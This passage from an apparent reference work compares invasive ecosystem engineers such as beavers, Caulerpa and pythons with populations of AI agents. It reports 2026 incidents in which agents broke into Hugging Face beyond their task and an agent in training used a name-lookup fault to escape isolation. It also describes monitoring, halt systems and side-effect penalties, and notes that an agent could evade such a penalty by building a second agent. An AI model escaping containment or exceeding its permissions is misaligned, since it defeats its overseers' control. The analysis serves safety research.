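Even a good observer can miss an engineer's early effects by recording the wrong things. In *Typology of the ecological impacts of biological invasions* (2025), Carneiro, Leroy and colleagues complain that ecologists often confuse how an invader acts with the effects it has. Predation, for example, is a mechanism, and the loss of a prey species is an impact. Their typology, settled after two rounds of voting by 60 experts, has 19 types of impact at six levels, from the individual organism to the non-living environment.

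The non-living part of a habitat matters most for ecosystem engineers, because their effects begin there. The scheme that the International Union for Conservation of Nature has adopted as its global standard counts only documented effects on native species, so it would not count an invader that had changed the soil or the flow of water but had not yet been shown to harm a native species.

Ecologists' priorities could add to this blind spot. *Expert perceptions of the relative importance of ecological impacts of biological invasions* (Courchamp, August 2026) reports a survey in which more than 400 specialists rated the same 19 types of impact. They considered species loss, population size and changes in the mix of species the most important. Changes in fire regime, microclimate and the sounds of a habitat consistently scored lower.

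These ratings would be a poor guide to what to monitor, although they are reasonable for invasions in general, since most invaders do not affect fires. Where cheatgrass spreads, fires become more frequent first, then sagebrush is lost, and then sage-grouse decline. The decline in sage-grouse matters most, but someone who monitored only that would not notice the problem until after the first two changes.

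### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Another approach is to observe how the habitat responds to small disturbances, rather than observing the invader. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) explains that many systems recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point, where a small push can move them into a different state. This effect, called critical slowing down, happens because the forces that return the system to normal weaken and, at the tipping point, vanish.

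Disturbing a whole lake to test it would usually be impractical, but weather and other events disturb it all the time. If it is recovering more slowly, each measurement in ordinary records should be more like the one before (higher autocorrelation), and the measurements should vary more widely.

The reason is easiest to see in a simple model. Let y be the distance between, say, the amount of algae in a lake and its normal level. Then

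next y = α × y + σ × (a random shock),

where α is the fraction of a deviation that remains one step later and σ is the typical size of the shocks. Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, their variance V is the part carried over from the previous step plus the part that new shocks add, so V = α²V + σ². Rearranging gives

V = σ² / (1 − α²).

The table sets σ at 1.

| α | Share of a disturbance left after five steps | Variance |
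|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 50.3 |

When α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large even though the shocks are no bigger. Doubling the size of the shocks would have the same effect, because it would multiply σ² by four. Someone who measured only variance could therefore mistake a run of stormy years for an approaching tipping point. Measuring autocorrelation would prevent this mistake, since α would still be 0.5, unless the storms themselves had begun to come in longer spells.

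Scheffer and colleagues report that autocorrelation rose significantly before all eight of the ancient climate shifts that one study examined. That is encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance that each record ended in a shift. To measure how often the signs give false alarms, they would also have needed records without a shift.

### Misses and false alarms

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, included both kinds of record. They used decades of plankton counts from nine lakes and cleaned the data in the way that best suited each method. The most successful method combined several species and was right 71% of the time on yearly data and 59% on monthly data. Both uncertainty ranges included 50%, the score of a coin toss. One widely used method, which tracks a single species through a moving window of years,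 was right only 29% of the time on yearly data.

A high detection rate can mislead if the false alarm rate is also high, as it was for one machine-learning program. On monthly data, one version flagged 92% of the series that were heading for a tipping point, but it also flagged 80% of those that were not. The study had 44 series that were heading for a tipping point and 242 that were not. In a set with that mix, the program would raise about 234 alarms, and about 40 of them, or 17%, would be right. Picking series at random would be right 15% of the time. Another version had the opposite problem, wrongly flagging only 23% of the series that were not heading for a tipping point but missing 88% of those that were.

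Early warning signs can fail partly because many sudden changes do not involve a tipping point. O'Brien and colleagues studied plant-like and animal plankton in each lake, 18 groups in all, and classified only four of the changes they found as critical transitions. Others followed a sudden change in conditions, which would not cause the lake to recover more slowly from disturbances beforehand.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, describe other ways a transition can happen without warning. A chance event can push a system into a transition while it is still recovering normally, or conditions can change faster than the system can adjust. In some models, recovery even speeds up before the transition. Conversely, Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems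 that always show the warning signs although they have no tipping point.

Better data would help only up to a point. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that error rates can be severe even under favourable assumptions, and that an indicator built on a model of the particular system can do better. A manager also has to act without knowing the outcome. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* found no warning signs in either bird's population, which could mean that neither was about to crash or that the method could not detect an approaching crash.

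### What the habitat models predict

Models of ecosystem engineering can be used to calculate when slower recovery should appear. The calculations here are this reference's own, derived from the equations published by Gonzalez and colleagues.

In the fixed-rate model, assume that the engineer tracks its habitat, so that its numbers always match the engineered habitat available. Franco and Fontanari also treat usable habitat as the limit on an engineer's growth, though real engineers may take time to adjust. If a small patch of engineered habitat appears in an otherwise untouched place, its occupants convert new ground at a rate of bT per unit of patch while the patch decays at the rate δ. The patch therefore shrinks at the rate δ − bT, and it takes a time of

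1 / (δ − bT)

to fall to about 37% of its original size. With T = 10 and δ = 8, the invasion succeeds once the engineering rate b passes 0.8.

| Engineering rate b | Rate at which the patch shrinks | Time to revert | Residents' lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.125 | none |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 | none |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | none |
| 0.79 | 0.1 | 10 | none |

Between b = 0.5 and b = 0.75, the time to revert rises sixfold while the residents suffer no lasting loss, so this time works well as an early sign. The rate of shrinking is even more useful because it falls in a straight line as b rises. Someone who measured a rate of 3 at b = 0.5 and 1 at b = 0.7 could extend the line to zero and find the threshold at b = 0.8.

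If a storm damages habitat where no engineers are present, the ground recovers at the rate ρ, whatever the value of b. Only patches that engineers have altered recover more slowly, so the observer has to watch those patches.

The sign fails when engineers help one another. In the non-linear model, conversion depends on the square of the number of engineers, so it is negligible when there are very few. A tiny patch therefore always disappears in a time of 1/δ, and the uninvaded state is always stable. A large introduction can still tip the system without any slowing beforehand. The next table uses the earlier example, with δ = 1, and the same assumptions, that engineers fill their habitat and that degraded ground has kept pace.

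| Strength of engineering c | Engineers needed to invade | Time to revert, tiny patch | Time to revert, patch of 0.5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 4.4 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.06 | 2.2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.125 | 0.89 | 1 | 2.4 |

(The last column uses the speed at which the patch starts to shrink.) Tests with tiny patches show no change even as the number of engineers needed to invade falls by four-fifths. Larger patches take longer to revert, but the slowing is clear only when the test patch is more than half the size that would start an invasion. The smallest tests are therefore the least informative in this model, although Scheffer and colleagues suggest that test disturbances can be very small and therefore safe.

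Recovery speed is most misleading as a warning sign when the engineer gains nothing from its changes. If something outside the habitat fixes the number of engineers at E, a small disturbance to the residents' habitat fades at the rate ρ + bE, so recovery is faster when there are more engineers. With ρ = 8 and b = 2, the recovery time, 1/(ρ + bE), falls from 0.125 with no engineers to 0.0125 with 36, by which point the residents have lost 90% of their habitat. The system has no tipping point to approach, so someone watching for slower recovery would miss the loss.

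The no-benefit model, in which an engineer gains nothing from the changes it makes to its habitat, is the better starting point for an indifferent AI. Slower recovery may reveal AI systems that spread by altering their surroundings. But somebody has to measure the altered habitat itself to detect steady damage from systems that people keep running for other reasons.

### What to measure for AI

Ecological indicators for AI are a recent idea. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, *npj Complexity*, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Most warning systems instead monitor the AI itself. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Something Mysterious Is Happening* borrows a method from intelligence agencies and lists seven patterns of behaviour that could signal progression towards loss of control.

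Monitoring behaviour makes sense for incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents knew they were going beyond their task. It would not have detected the problem at the data centres in Virginia, because the backup supplies there worked as their owners had configured them. That kind of harm shows up in the surroundings, and the ecological models suggest three things to measure there.

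| Measure | What it corresponds to | Example on a public wiki | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Abundance | Agents editing each week | An update can change what every agent does overnight |
| Converted share | Engineered or degraded habitat as a share of the total | Share of pages that agents have overwritten or that people can no longer edit | The few pages that matter most may change first |
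| Time to revert | Recovery after a small alteration | Days until a damaged page is back to normal | It can improve while the damage grows |

The number of agents matters most if agents collaborate, because in Crawley and Tanaka's model only a collaborating group has a critical size. Outsiders will struggle to count agents, since one busy agent can look like ten. The companies that run the agents could count them far more easily.

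The share of a habitat that has been converted depends on the total it is measured against. For example, new requests for crawlers to stay away covered a far larger share of the web's most important sources than of its text as a whole. A measure that ignored how much people used each page would have made the change look small.

Time to revert can get shorter while the problem gets worse. Data centres in Virginia returned to the grid much faster in July 2026 than in July 2024, but the loss was about two and a half times as large.

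Comparing the rate of alteration directly with the rate of repair avoids some of these problems. If agents spoil 300 pages a day and volunteers restore 200, the backlog grows by 100 a day, regardless of how many agents there are or how quickly the volunteers fix any single page. At their busiest, the agents on DseWiki made about 1,900 edits a day while one moderator deleted their pages by hand, and it was clear without a theory of tipping points that the moderator was falling behind.

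All these measures need a record of what was normal before, and somebody has to decide in advance which readings call for action. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, note that prominent rules for AI provide for revision but do not specify what information would prompt it. They see advantages in that flexibility, because nobody can foresee every case, but they also want risk thresholds that trigger a response in time. Given how often the warnings failed in lakes, it would make sense for a first alarm to trigger a small step, such as a closer look.

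### Who was watching in 2026

Volunteers did much of the early monitoring. DseWiki's moderator began cleaning up nine days after the agents' first posts, and other volunteers later found what seemed to be similar activity on other websites.

This was impressive work, but it could reveal only some kinds of activity. Volunteers can find text that agents leave on public pages, especially on sites that keep old versions, but they cannot see an agent read a database or try a password. OpenAI later notified many more organisations than the number of websites volunteers had found. This suggests that the public traces were a small part of the agents' activity, although many of those cases involved only visits to public sites.

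Detection was also easier on quiet sites. A handful of new edits stood out on DseWiki because it was almost dormant, but they would have been lost among the ordinary edits on a site as busy as Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation found the agents' traffic by searching its own records, which outsiders could not have done.

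## Stopping an engineer before it is widespread

Noticing an invader early helps only if somebody can then act. In the habitat models, acting early means reducing either the number of engineers or b, the rate at which each one alters its surroundings. Ecologists have long experience of reducing numbers but almost none of reducing b, because they cannot make an animal such as a beaver build smaller dams, whereas AI developers can try to do both.

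### Fewer arrivals

Nearly 40,000 species have established themselves outside their native range (Richardson, Bacher and colleagues, 2026, *Biological invasions*). Most do little damage, but nobody can reliably identify the few that will be harmful. Ricciardi (2026), in *Do globally increasing invasion rates threaten ecosystem sustainability?*, therefore argues for reducing the total number of arrivals instead of trying to keep out particular species.

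The main evidence comes from 17 large freshwater and marine ecosystems. For every ten additional introduced species, an ecosystem had about one more that had wiped out or severely reduced a native population. A linear fit explained 85% of the variation in the number of these harmful species. Ricciardi calls this ecological roulette because each arrival is another chance of such harm.

If each invader independently has a chance p of being disruptive, the chance that at least one of n invaders is disruptive is

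1 − (1 − p)^n.

(This is the ordinary rule for independent chances, not a result from Ricciardi's paper.) With p = 0.1, it gives:

| Invaders | Chance of at least one disruptive invader | Expected number of disruptive invaders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 65% | 1 |
| 20 | 88% | 2 |
| 40 | 99% | 4 |

A lake with 40 invaders is still worth protecting from new ones, even though at least one of the 40 is almost certainly disruptive already (middle column). The last column rises at the same rate throughout, so keeping out the forty-first invader prevents as much expected damage as keeping out the first.

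A fixed p may be too simple, because some invaders are harmless for decades until the climate warms or another species arrives. Invaders can also do damage together that none would do alone. In the lower Great Lakes, tens of thousands of water birds have died in recurring outbreaks of botulism. Zebra and quagga mussels filter the water, which lets in more light, and algae grow thickly on the bottom. When the algae rot, they use up the oxygen, and botulism bacteria multiply. The mussels take in the bacteria, a fish called the round goby eats the mussels, and loons eat the gobies. The same invaders had lived together in Europe for decades without any record of such deaths.

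If such combinations were common, the danger would grow faster than the number of invaders, because doubling the species from ten to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Ricciardi thinks this is possible but cites reviews that found invaders offset one another's effects more often than they reinforced them. The straight-line trend across the 17 ecosystems also shows no acceleration.

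The best evidence that prevention works comes from the Great Lakes, where organisms arrive in the ballast water that ships carry for stability. Canada in 2006 and the United States in 2008 tightened the ballast rules for ocean-going ships entering the St Lawrence Seaway, and the rate of new invasions fell by 85%. The rules did not require anyone to predict which species would do harm. With that reduction, three invaders arrive in a period that would have brought 20, and the chance that at least one is disruptive falls from 88% to 27%.

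When the formula is applied to AI, a new model or a new kind of task is closer to a new species than another copy of the same model is. Copies of one model are not independent trials, because they share its tendencies. If the model tends to break into servers when it gets stuck, so does every copy. A rare fault is still more likely to show up among many copies, since they meet different circumstances. Nobody has measured p for new models or new kinds of task.

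Closing a route still makes sense when p is unknown. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes containing models in isolated environments during research. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Isolation works like the ballast rules, and the ecological evidence supports it fairly directly. But it can fail, as it did on 20 September, when an agent in training found a fault in the system that matches website names to addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot.

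### A seaweed in a California lagoon

In June 2000, divers surveying eelgrass in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, north of San Diego, found *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a fast-growing green seaweed popular in aquariums. It carpets the sea bed and traps sediment, which makes it an ecosystem engineer, though it also competes with seagrass for light.

Biologists already knew how far the seaweed could spread. In 1984 it covered about one square metre off Monaco. By 1989 it covered about a hectare, and by the end of 2000 it had colonised about 131 square kilometres of the Mediterranean sea bed, off six countries.

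In California, crews began treatment 17 days after the discovery. They covered each patch with a black tarpaulin, sealed the edges and pumped chlorine underneath, which also killed everything else under the tarpaulin. That summer a second infestation appeared in Huntington Harbour, further up the coast, and crews treated it similarly. Divers last found the seaweed in 2002 but kept searching until officials declared it eradicated in July 2006. The whole effort cost more than $7 million.

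Lars Anderson, a weed scientist who took part, explained in 2005 that the work started quickly because experts identified the seaweed promptly, a diving crew was already working at the site, and staff at the regional water board treated the discovery like an oil spill, which released emergency money. None of this depended on proof that the seaweed would spread in California. It might not have spread as far there as it did in the Mediterranean, where it later retreated from many places for reasons that are still unclear.

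Searching for surviving fragments took much longer than killing the growth that had been found. Nearly four years passed between the last find and the declaration of eradication, because a fragment that divers had missed could have restarted the invasion. OpenAI has a similar job after the incidents of 2026. Finding out where else the agents had been took far longer than stopping them.

### Small patches first

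A famous success is little evidence of how often eradication works. Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002), in *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?*, examined 53 infestations of 18 weed species that California's agriculture department had tried to eradicate. Infestations smaller than a hectare could usually be eradicated. The department had eradicated about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares and a quarter of those between 101 and 1,000. Costs rose steeply with size, and Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought success very unlikely above 1,000 hectares with realistic resources.

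Some of the larger projects were still under way, so the final success rates may be higher. Even so, the chance to stop an infestation can pass quickly. An infestation that doubles in area every year grows from one hectare to a hundred in less than seven years. A population of AI agents that doubled every day would grow by the same factor in less than a week.

Most invasions consist of several patches, and *Controlling the Spread of Plant Invasions* (Moody and Mack, 1988) showed why attacking the biggest is often a mistake. Plants spread outwards from the edge of a patch, and small patches have more edge for their area.

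Suppose a main patch has a radius of 100 metres, ten outlying patches each have a radius of 10 metres, and every edge advances 10 metres a year.

| | Main patch | Ten outlying patches together |
|---|---|---|
| Area now | 3.1 hectares | 0.3 hectares |
| Area after ten years | 12.6 hectares | 38 hectares |

A crew that can clear only 0.3 hectares could remove all the outlying patches and prevent 38 hectares of invasion. If it cleared the same area around the rim of the main patch, it would prevent about 0.6 hectares. (This assumes that the patches don't run into one another.)

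The advice to clear small patches first can fail if the main patch keeps producing new ones. If it starts five patches a year and searchers find only four of them, the missed patches would cover about 12 hectares after ten years, nearly as much as the main patch. Searching for small patches can also cost more than clearing them. If a species has an establishment threshold, the smallest patches may die out on their own, so the crew would do better to clear patches that have just passed the threshold. If the main patch is about to destroy the last habitat of a resident species, the crew should clear it first.

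The rule about small patches may matter less for AI, because one company can often stop the main population of copies at once. Copies running on other people's computers would be like the outlying patches, and they would be harder to stop.

### Enlarging agent populations step by step

Crawley and Tanaka, whose equations give a collaborating group of agents a critical size, propose "population pacing". Developers would enlarge groups of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and keep deployed groups below the estimated critical size. They would also do "ecological red teaming", testing whether a group could start to grow by itself. They would measure how the group's success rate changes with its size, how many new agents the computing power it seized could support, and how fast people shut down unauthorised agents. Developers would have to repeat this for every new generation of models,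 because smaller groups can start to grow by themselves when the agents are more capable.

In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of its attempts to add members but needs a 20% success rate to sustain itself. The group looks safe, but the number of agents could grow without limit if the same agents were in a group of more than about 463.

Measuring the trend would be harder than the proposal suggests. In this example, doubling the group from 16 to 32 agents raises its success rate only from 10% to about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 3,300 attempts with each group size, or nearly 160,000 individual agent runs. Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take only about 270 attempts with each group size, because the larger group succeeds 18% of the time, but 256 is already more than half the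 critical size. Smaller increases in group size are safer but give testers less information, as with the tiny test patches in the model where engineers help one another.

Ecology offers more evidence for the reasoning behind pacing than for pacing itself. Animals can do better in groups, and Crawley and Tanaka cite a 1932 experiment in which goldfish survived longer together than alone. But ecologists do not release an invader in larger and larger batches to find out when it will take hold, so there is no record of whether pacing works.

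Testers would also need to wipe the environment between steps, because a failed group can make it easier for the next one to succeed, as in the model by Gonzalez and colleagues. Otherwise a group of 32 agents might succeed only because an earlier group of 16 had left notes.

### Licences, tags and bounties

Burmese pythons probably reached the Florida Everglades when pet owners released a few before 1985. Raccoons and opossums there have since declined by 99%. *Python Hunting*, a 2025 law article by Stone and Stone, uses the pythons as a model for "abandoned AI", meaning robots that keep operating after their owners have died, moved away or gone bankrupt. In one example, a driverless taxi roams the streets indefinitely and pays for its electricity out of its fares.

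Florida sorts wild animals into three classes and bans keeping Class I animals, such as tigers, as pets. Class II animals, such as wolves, require a permit that costs $140 a year. Class III permits are free, though many common pets need no permit. Importing a non-native animal for sale or releasing one also requires permission. Since 2017 the state has paid selected hunters an hourly wage to remove pythons, plus at least $50 for each snake longer than four feet and $200 for a nest.

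Stone and Stone would license the inventors and manufacturers of risky robots, test each design before sale, and register individual machines as states register cars. They also suggest criminal penalties for abandoning a machine. Makers might have to use materials that wear out, so that an abandoned machine eventually stops. Because the person responsible may be impossible to find or unable to pay, regulators would collect money in advance for bounties and repairs.

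The pythons are weak evidence about licensing. Stone and Stone admit that Florida is losing its fight against them, but the state added pythons to its list of high-risk reptiles only in 2021, decades after the first releases, so the failure doesn't show whether earlier licensing would have worked. Pythons are also predators, so the comparison applies to how an invader arrives, not how it does harm.

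Grass carp are a closer precedent for machines that wear out. Many US states allow people to stock grass carp for weed control only if the fish are sterile, and a federal programme inspects them. Sterile carp still strip a pond of its plants, but their numbers fall unless somebody adds more. An AI agent would be similarly limited if its permission to use computers expired after a day and it couldn't renew the permission itself.

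Tags and bounties suit robots much better than they suit the agents that caused trouble in 2026. Tags would have been useful that July, when Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. However, a number plate works because it is fixed to a part the car is hard to drive without, and software can run without its tag. Florida makes it harder to breed snakes for its bounty by paying only hunters it has selected, but anyone could copy an AI agent in seconds and then claim to have caught it.

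### Stopping within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks the models running in the company's research infrastructure. The system cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop its job.

The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how the system works. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model at work. If they find a problem, they can raise an alarm or send the job's number to Control Room. A job must request computing each time it needs more output, and the software that runs the model then checks whether the job still has permission. The software stores recent permissions briefly, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research,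 and the company is extending it to other research. Services for customers have separate arrangements.

日本時事新聞 reports that in the escape on 20 September, monitoring detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. Control Room would remove nearly all of that delay if most of it was spent carrying out a decision to stop the job, but would make little difference if it was spent deciding. OpenAI has since arranged for jobs to stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so stopping that kind of breach no longer depends on a person's decision.

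At the average pace of the agents' busiest week on DseWiki, a 35-second delay in halting them would allow less than one edit, and a delay of two and a half hours would allow about 190. Both delays are much shorter than the nine days that passed before the moderator began cleaning up. The benefit of a halt system therefore probably depends more on how soon someone detects the problem than on how fast the system stops the agents.

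One large advantage of a halt system over chlorine is that mistakes do much less harm. Stopping a harmless job wastes some computing time, and OpenAI can usually restart it, whereas a mistaken treatment in the lagoon would have killed eelgrass and everything living in it. The company can therefore act on weaker evidence and accept many more false alarms.

The evidence on weeds and seaweed supports acting quickly, but a central off switch has no real counterpart in ecology, because wild invaders don't need an owner's permission to keep going. An AI agent that gets a model running on somebody else's computer doesn't need its owner's permission either. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already written on websites or changed in programs.

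### Training agents to leave things alone

The remaining approach is to lower the engineering rate itself. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, discussed penalising an AI system for its side effects during training. In its basic form, the training score becomes

score = R − λ × D,

where R is the reward for doing the task, D measures how much the agent has changed its surroundings compared with some baseline, and λ sets how much the changes count.

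Suppose an agent can finish a research task well by filling a public wiki with notes (R = 10, D = 3), finish it less well by working alone (R = 7, D = 0.5), or do nothing.

| λ | Fill the wiki | Work alone | Do nothing | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 | Fill the wiki |
| 1 | 7 | 6.5 | 0 | Fill the wiki |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | Work alone |
| 20 | −50 | −3 | 0 | Do nothing |

Here the penalty works if λ is between 1.2 and 14. A smaller λ has no effect, and a larger one makes the agent useless. A developer would not know this range in advance, and it would differ from task to task.

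The choice of baseline also causes problems. If D compares the world with how it was at the start, the agent gains by preventing other people's changes as well as avoiding changes of its own, so it might stop a moderator from tidying the wiki. If D compares the world with what would have happened without the agent, the agent may undo its own good work. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Once it has the reward, the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. They propose comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and measuring how much harder the action makes it to reach other situations.

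Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure instead how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. In simplified form,

D = the average of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could expect to do at goal i afterwards. This discourages an agent from breaking things and also from gathering power, because both change what it could do later. But it measures the agent's options, not people's. A change that ruins a habitat for its residents and makes no difference to any of the agent's chosen goals would cost the agent nothing, and that is the kind of harm to expect from an indifferent AI. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has also pointed out that an agent might escape such a penalty by building a second agent to do the work.

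Penalizing each agent only for the difference it makes can also greatly understate the harm when there are many agents. In the no-benefit model, with the numbers used earlier (T = 10, ρ = 8, b = 2), 36 engineers remove nine of the residents' ten units of habitat. Taking away any one engineer would restore only about 0.026 units, because the others would convert most of the habitat it left. The penalties for all 36 would therefore cover about 0.9 units, a tenth of the real loss. An agent alone in the same habitat would be penalized for two units. Developers who used such a penalty would need to measure each agent's effect in undamaged surroundings, or penalize each agent for a share of the total loss.

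So the habitat models support lowering b but not any particular penalty, and ecology has no field evidence to add. The evidence from AI is limited too. Turner and two colleagues reported in 2020 that their method avoided many side effects in SafeLife, a game in which agents move through patterns of living cells, and that the agents still completed their tasks. Most other published tests also used small simulated worlds, where a program can track everything that changes, but nobody has a comparable record of changes for the open web.

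In November 2026, OpenAI described four main safeguards: training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. It did not list penalties for side effects by name, though the training could include one. OpenAI's experiment with ordinary instructions and controls after the Hugging Face break-in is better evidence that developers can lower the engineering rate, although it covered only one kind of damage.

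## Removing an established engineer and restoring what it changed

Removing an engineer that has already spread does not restore the habitat. In the fixed-rate model, conversion stops as soon as the last invader is gone, but engineered habitat still has to decay at the reversion rate δ, and degraded ground has to become usable again at the recovery rate ρ. Either step can take far longer than the removal. In Tierra del Fuego, trappers can remove most of the beavers from a valley in one summer, but the forest may need more than a century to return, if it returns at all.

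### From twenty beavers to 200,000 dams

According to National Geographic, Argentina's military flew ten pairs of beavers from Manitoba to Lake Fagnano in 1946, hoping to start a fur trade. The Wildlife Society, an American association of wildlife biologists, says the authorities banned hunting for three decades to let the population grow. Pelt prices then fell, and much of the terrain was too rugged for hunters. By the 1990s the beavers had reached the South American mainland.

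*Mapping the status of the North American beaver invasion* (Huertas Herrera, Lencinas and colleagues, 2020) counted 206,203 dams on satellite and aerial images of the archipelago. Ground checks showed the method missed about 12% of dams, so the true number is probably higher.

Estimates of the damage differ. *Castores, visones y perros asilvestrados entre las especies invasoras* (La Prensa Austral, 2026) puts the population at about 110,000 and the altered native forest at more than 27,000 hectares. *Equivalent impacts of logging and beaver activities on aboveground carbon stock loss* (Miranda, Hoyos-Santillan and colleagues, 2023) attributes about 19,000 hectares of forest loss in the Chilean part to beavers between 1986 and 2019, and cites an earlier estimate of 31,476 hectares for the Argentine part. Together these come to about 50,000 hectares, although the Argentine figure may include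 some grassland and bog.

Logging also destroyed forest in the Chilean part of the archipelago. Miranda and colleagues found that it cleared about 15,000 hectares over the same years, and that the forest lost nearly as much carbon to logging as to beavers (1.2 million tonnes against 1.4 million). The area lost to beavers was about 20% smaller in the second half of the period than in the first. Trapping may have helped, or the beavers may have been running out of new streams, since they had colonised 98% of the archipelago's river basins.

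### Why the beeches do not return

Beavers cut down trees around their ponds and drown the trees that stand in the water. The forest grows back where they cut trees without flooding the ground. In *Landscape Variables Influence over Active Restoration Strategies of Nothofagus Forests*, Martínez Pastur, Cellini and colleagues (2021) found about 94 young beeches per square metre in these areas, compared with 55 in old-growth forest. They found only about one per square metre in old ponds, which beavers had left at least five years earlier. Some ponds still had no new forest more than 20 years after the beavers left.

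The main tree, the lenga beech, regenerates from seedlings that survive for years in the shade and grow when an old tree falls. A flood kills both the seedlings and the mature trees. When the pond drains, grasses cover the wet ground, and few beech seeds reach it because the nearest living trees are further away. Traps in the old ponds caught about 1% as many seeds as traps in old-growth forest.

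Researchers disagree about which obstacle to forest recovery matters most. For *Determining Abiotic and Biotic Factors that Limit Transplanted Nothofagus pumilio Seedling Success* (2014), Henn, Anderson and colleagues cleared plots in abandoned beaver ponds and planted lenga seedlings. Fewer seedlings survived where grasses and other herbs grew back thicker. They think the meadows may be an alternative stable state, one that sustains itself without beavers. The model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that degraded ground always recovers at a fixed rate.

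The planting trial by Martínez Pastur and colleagues suggests that tree seedlings can survive on ground that beavers once flooded. After three years, 39% of lenga seedlings were alive near the old dams, compared with 46% where beavers had cut the trees but not flooded the ground. But survival was 21% at the other end of the ponds, where the streams enter, and seedlings in both parts of the ponds grew less than half as fast as those on the unflooded ground.

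A hardier species, the ñire beech, might take over the meadows first and prepare the ground for lenga. This would fit the general advice in *Using ecosystem engineers to enhance multiple ecosystem processes* (Byers, 2022) that introducing a helpful engineer can restore a habitat faster than people can by changing the physical conditions themselves. *Vegetation dynamics on abandoned beaver ponds on Navarino Island* (2009) reports that the beeches returning to old ponds there are mostly ñire. But when Martínez Pastur and colleagues planted ñire at four sites, 41% survived where annual rainfall exceeded 400 millimetres and 4% survived where it was drier.

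Planting is also laborious. A project by UN-REDD, the United Nations programme on forests and climate, set out 22,696 plants on 27 hectares in Chile, fenced out cattle and put a guard around each plant. At that density, 19,000 hectares would need about 16 million plants, though areas where beavers only cut trees would need few or none. Guanacos, wild relatives of the llama, eat many of the seedlings. A lenga that survives takes 110 to 170 years to reach a trunk diameter of 40 centimetres, according to Miranda and colleagues.

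### Catching the last beaver

Commercial hunting in the 1990s and 2000s failed to control the beavers, and in 2008 Argentina and Chile agreed to eradicate them. In *A leap in scale for invasive species management*, Jusim, Goijman and Schiavini (2025) analysed a trial in seven parts of Argentine Tierra del Fuego. Between 2015 and 2018, ten trappers worked in 505 colonies and caught 1,012 beavers. From these results, the researchers estimate that clearing the whole Argentine side would cost $31 million over 17 years, and they conclude that eradication is feasible.

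The trial also showed how hard it is to remove every beaver. In one valley near Ushuaia, trappers removed 204 beavers in just over three months, and 65% of the catch came in the first week of work on each stretch of stream. Nine of 26 cameras still recorded beavers after the trappers had declared stretches clear. Some of these animals may have come from outside the valley, which has no natural barrier. "If you leave even one beaver behind, the eradication fails," Jusim told The Wildlife Society. The western peat bogs were so remote that the team could not afford to work there. Near some river mouths, trappers would have to use non-lethal traps and check them daily to protect an endangered otter.

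Chile ran its own trials in a $7.8 million project that produced a 15-year management plan. The regional council had still not approved the plan when the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization published its *Terminal evaluation of the project "Strengthening and development of instruments"* (2023). The plan starts on the mainland, to stop the beavers moving north. La Prensa Austral reports that the Wildlife Conservation Society, which carried out trials in Chile, sent a regional plan to the environment ministry and had received no answer by 2024. The society is now measuring how dams and their removal affect the water and the greenhouse gases in peat bogs. Eighty years after the release, neither country has begun removing beavers across its whole territory.

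In the valley near Ushuaia, trappers left two colonies alone until the end of the summer because tour operators were taking visitors to see them. The delay was small, but it shows how others can come to depend on an invader. In San Francisco Bay, an endangered bird came to depend on one.

### A bird that had moved into the invader

In the 1970s the US Army Corps of Engineers planted an Atlantic cordgrass in San Francisco Bay to restore marshes. It crossed with the native cordgrass, and the hybrids grew taller and denser than either parent. They trapped sediment and spread over open mud where shorebirds feed. This makes them ecosystem engineers, though they also crowd out the native grass.

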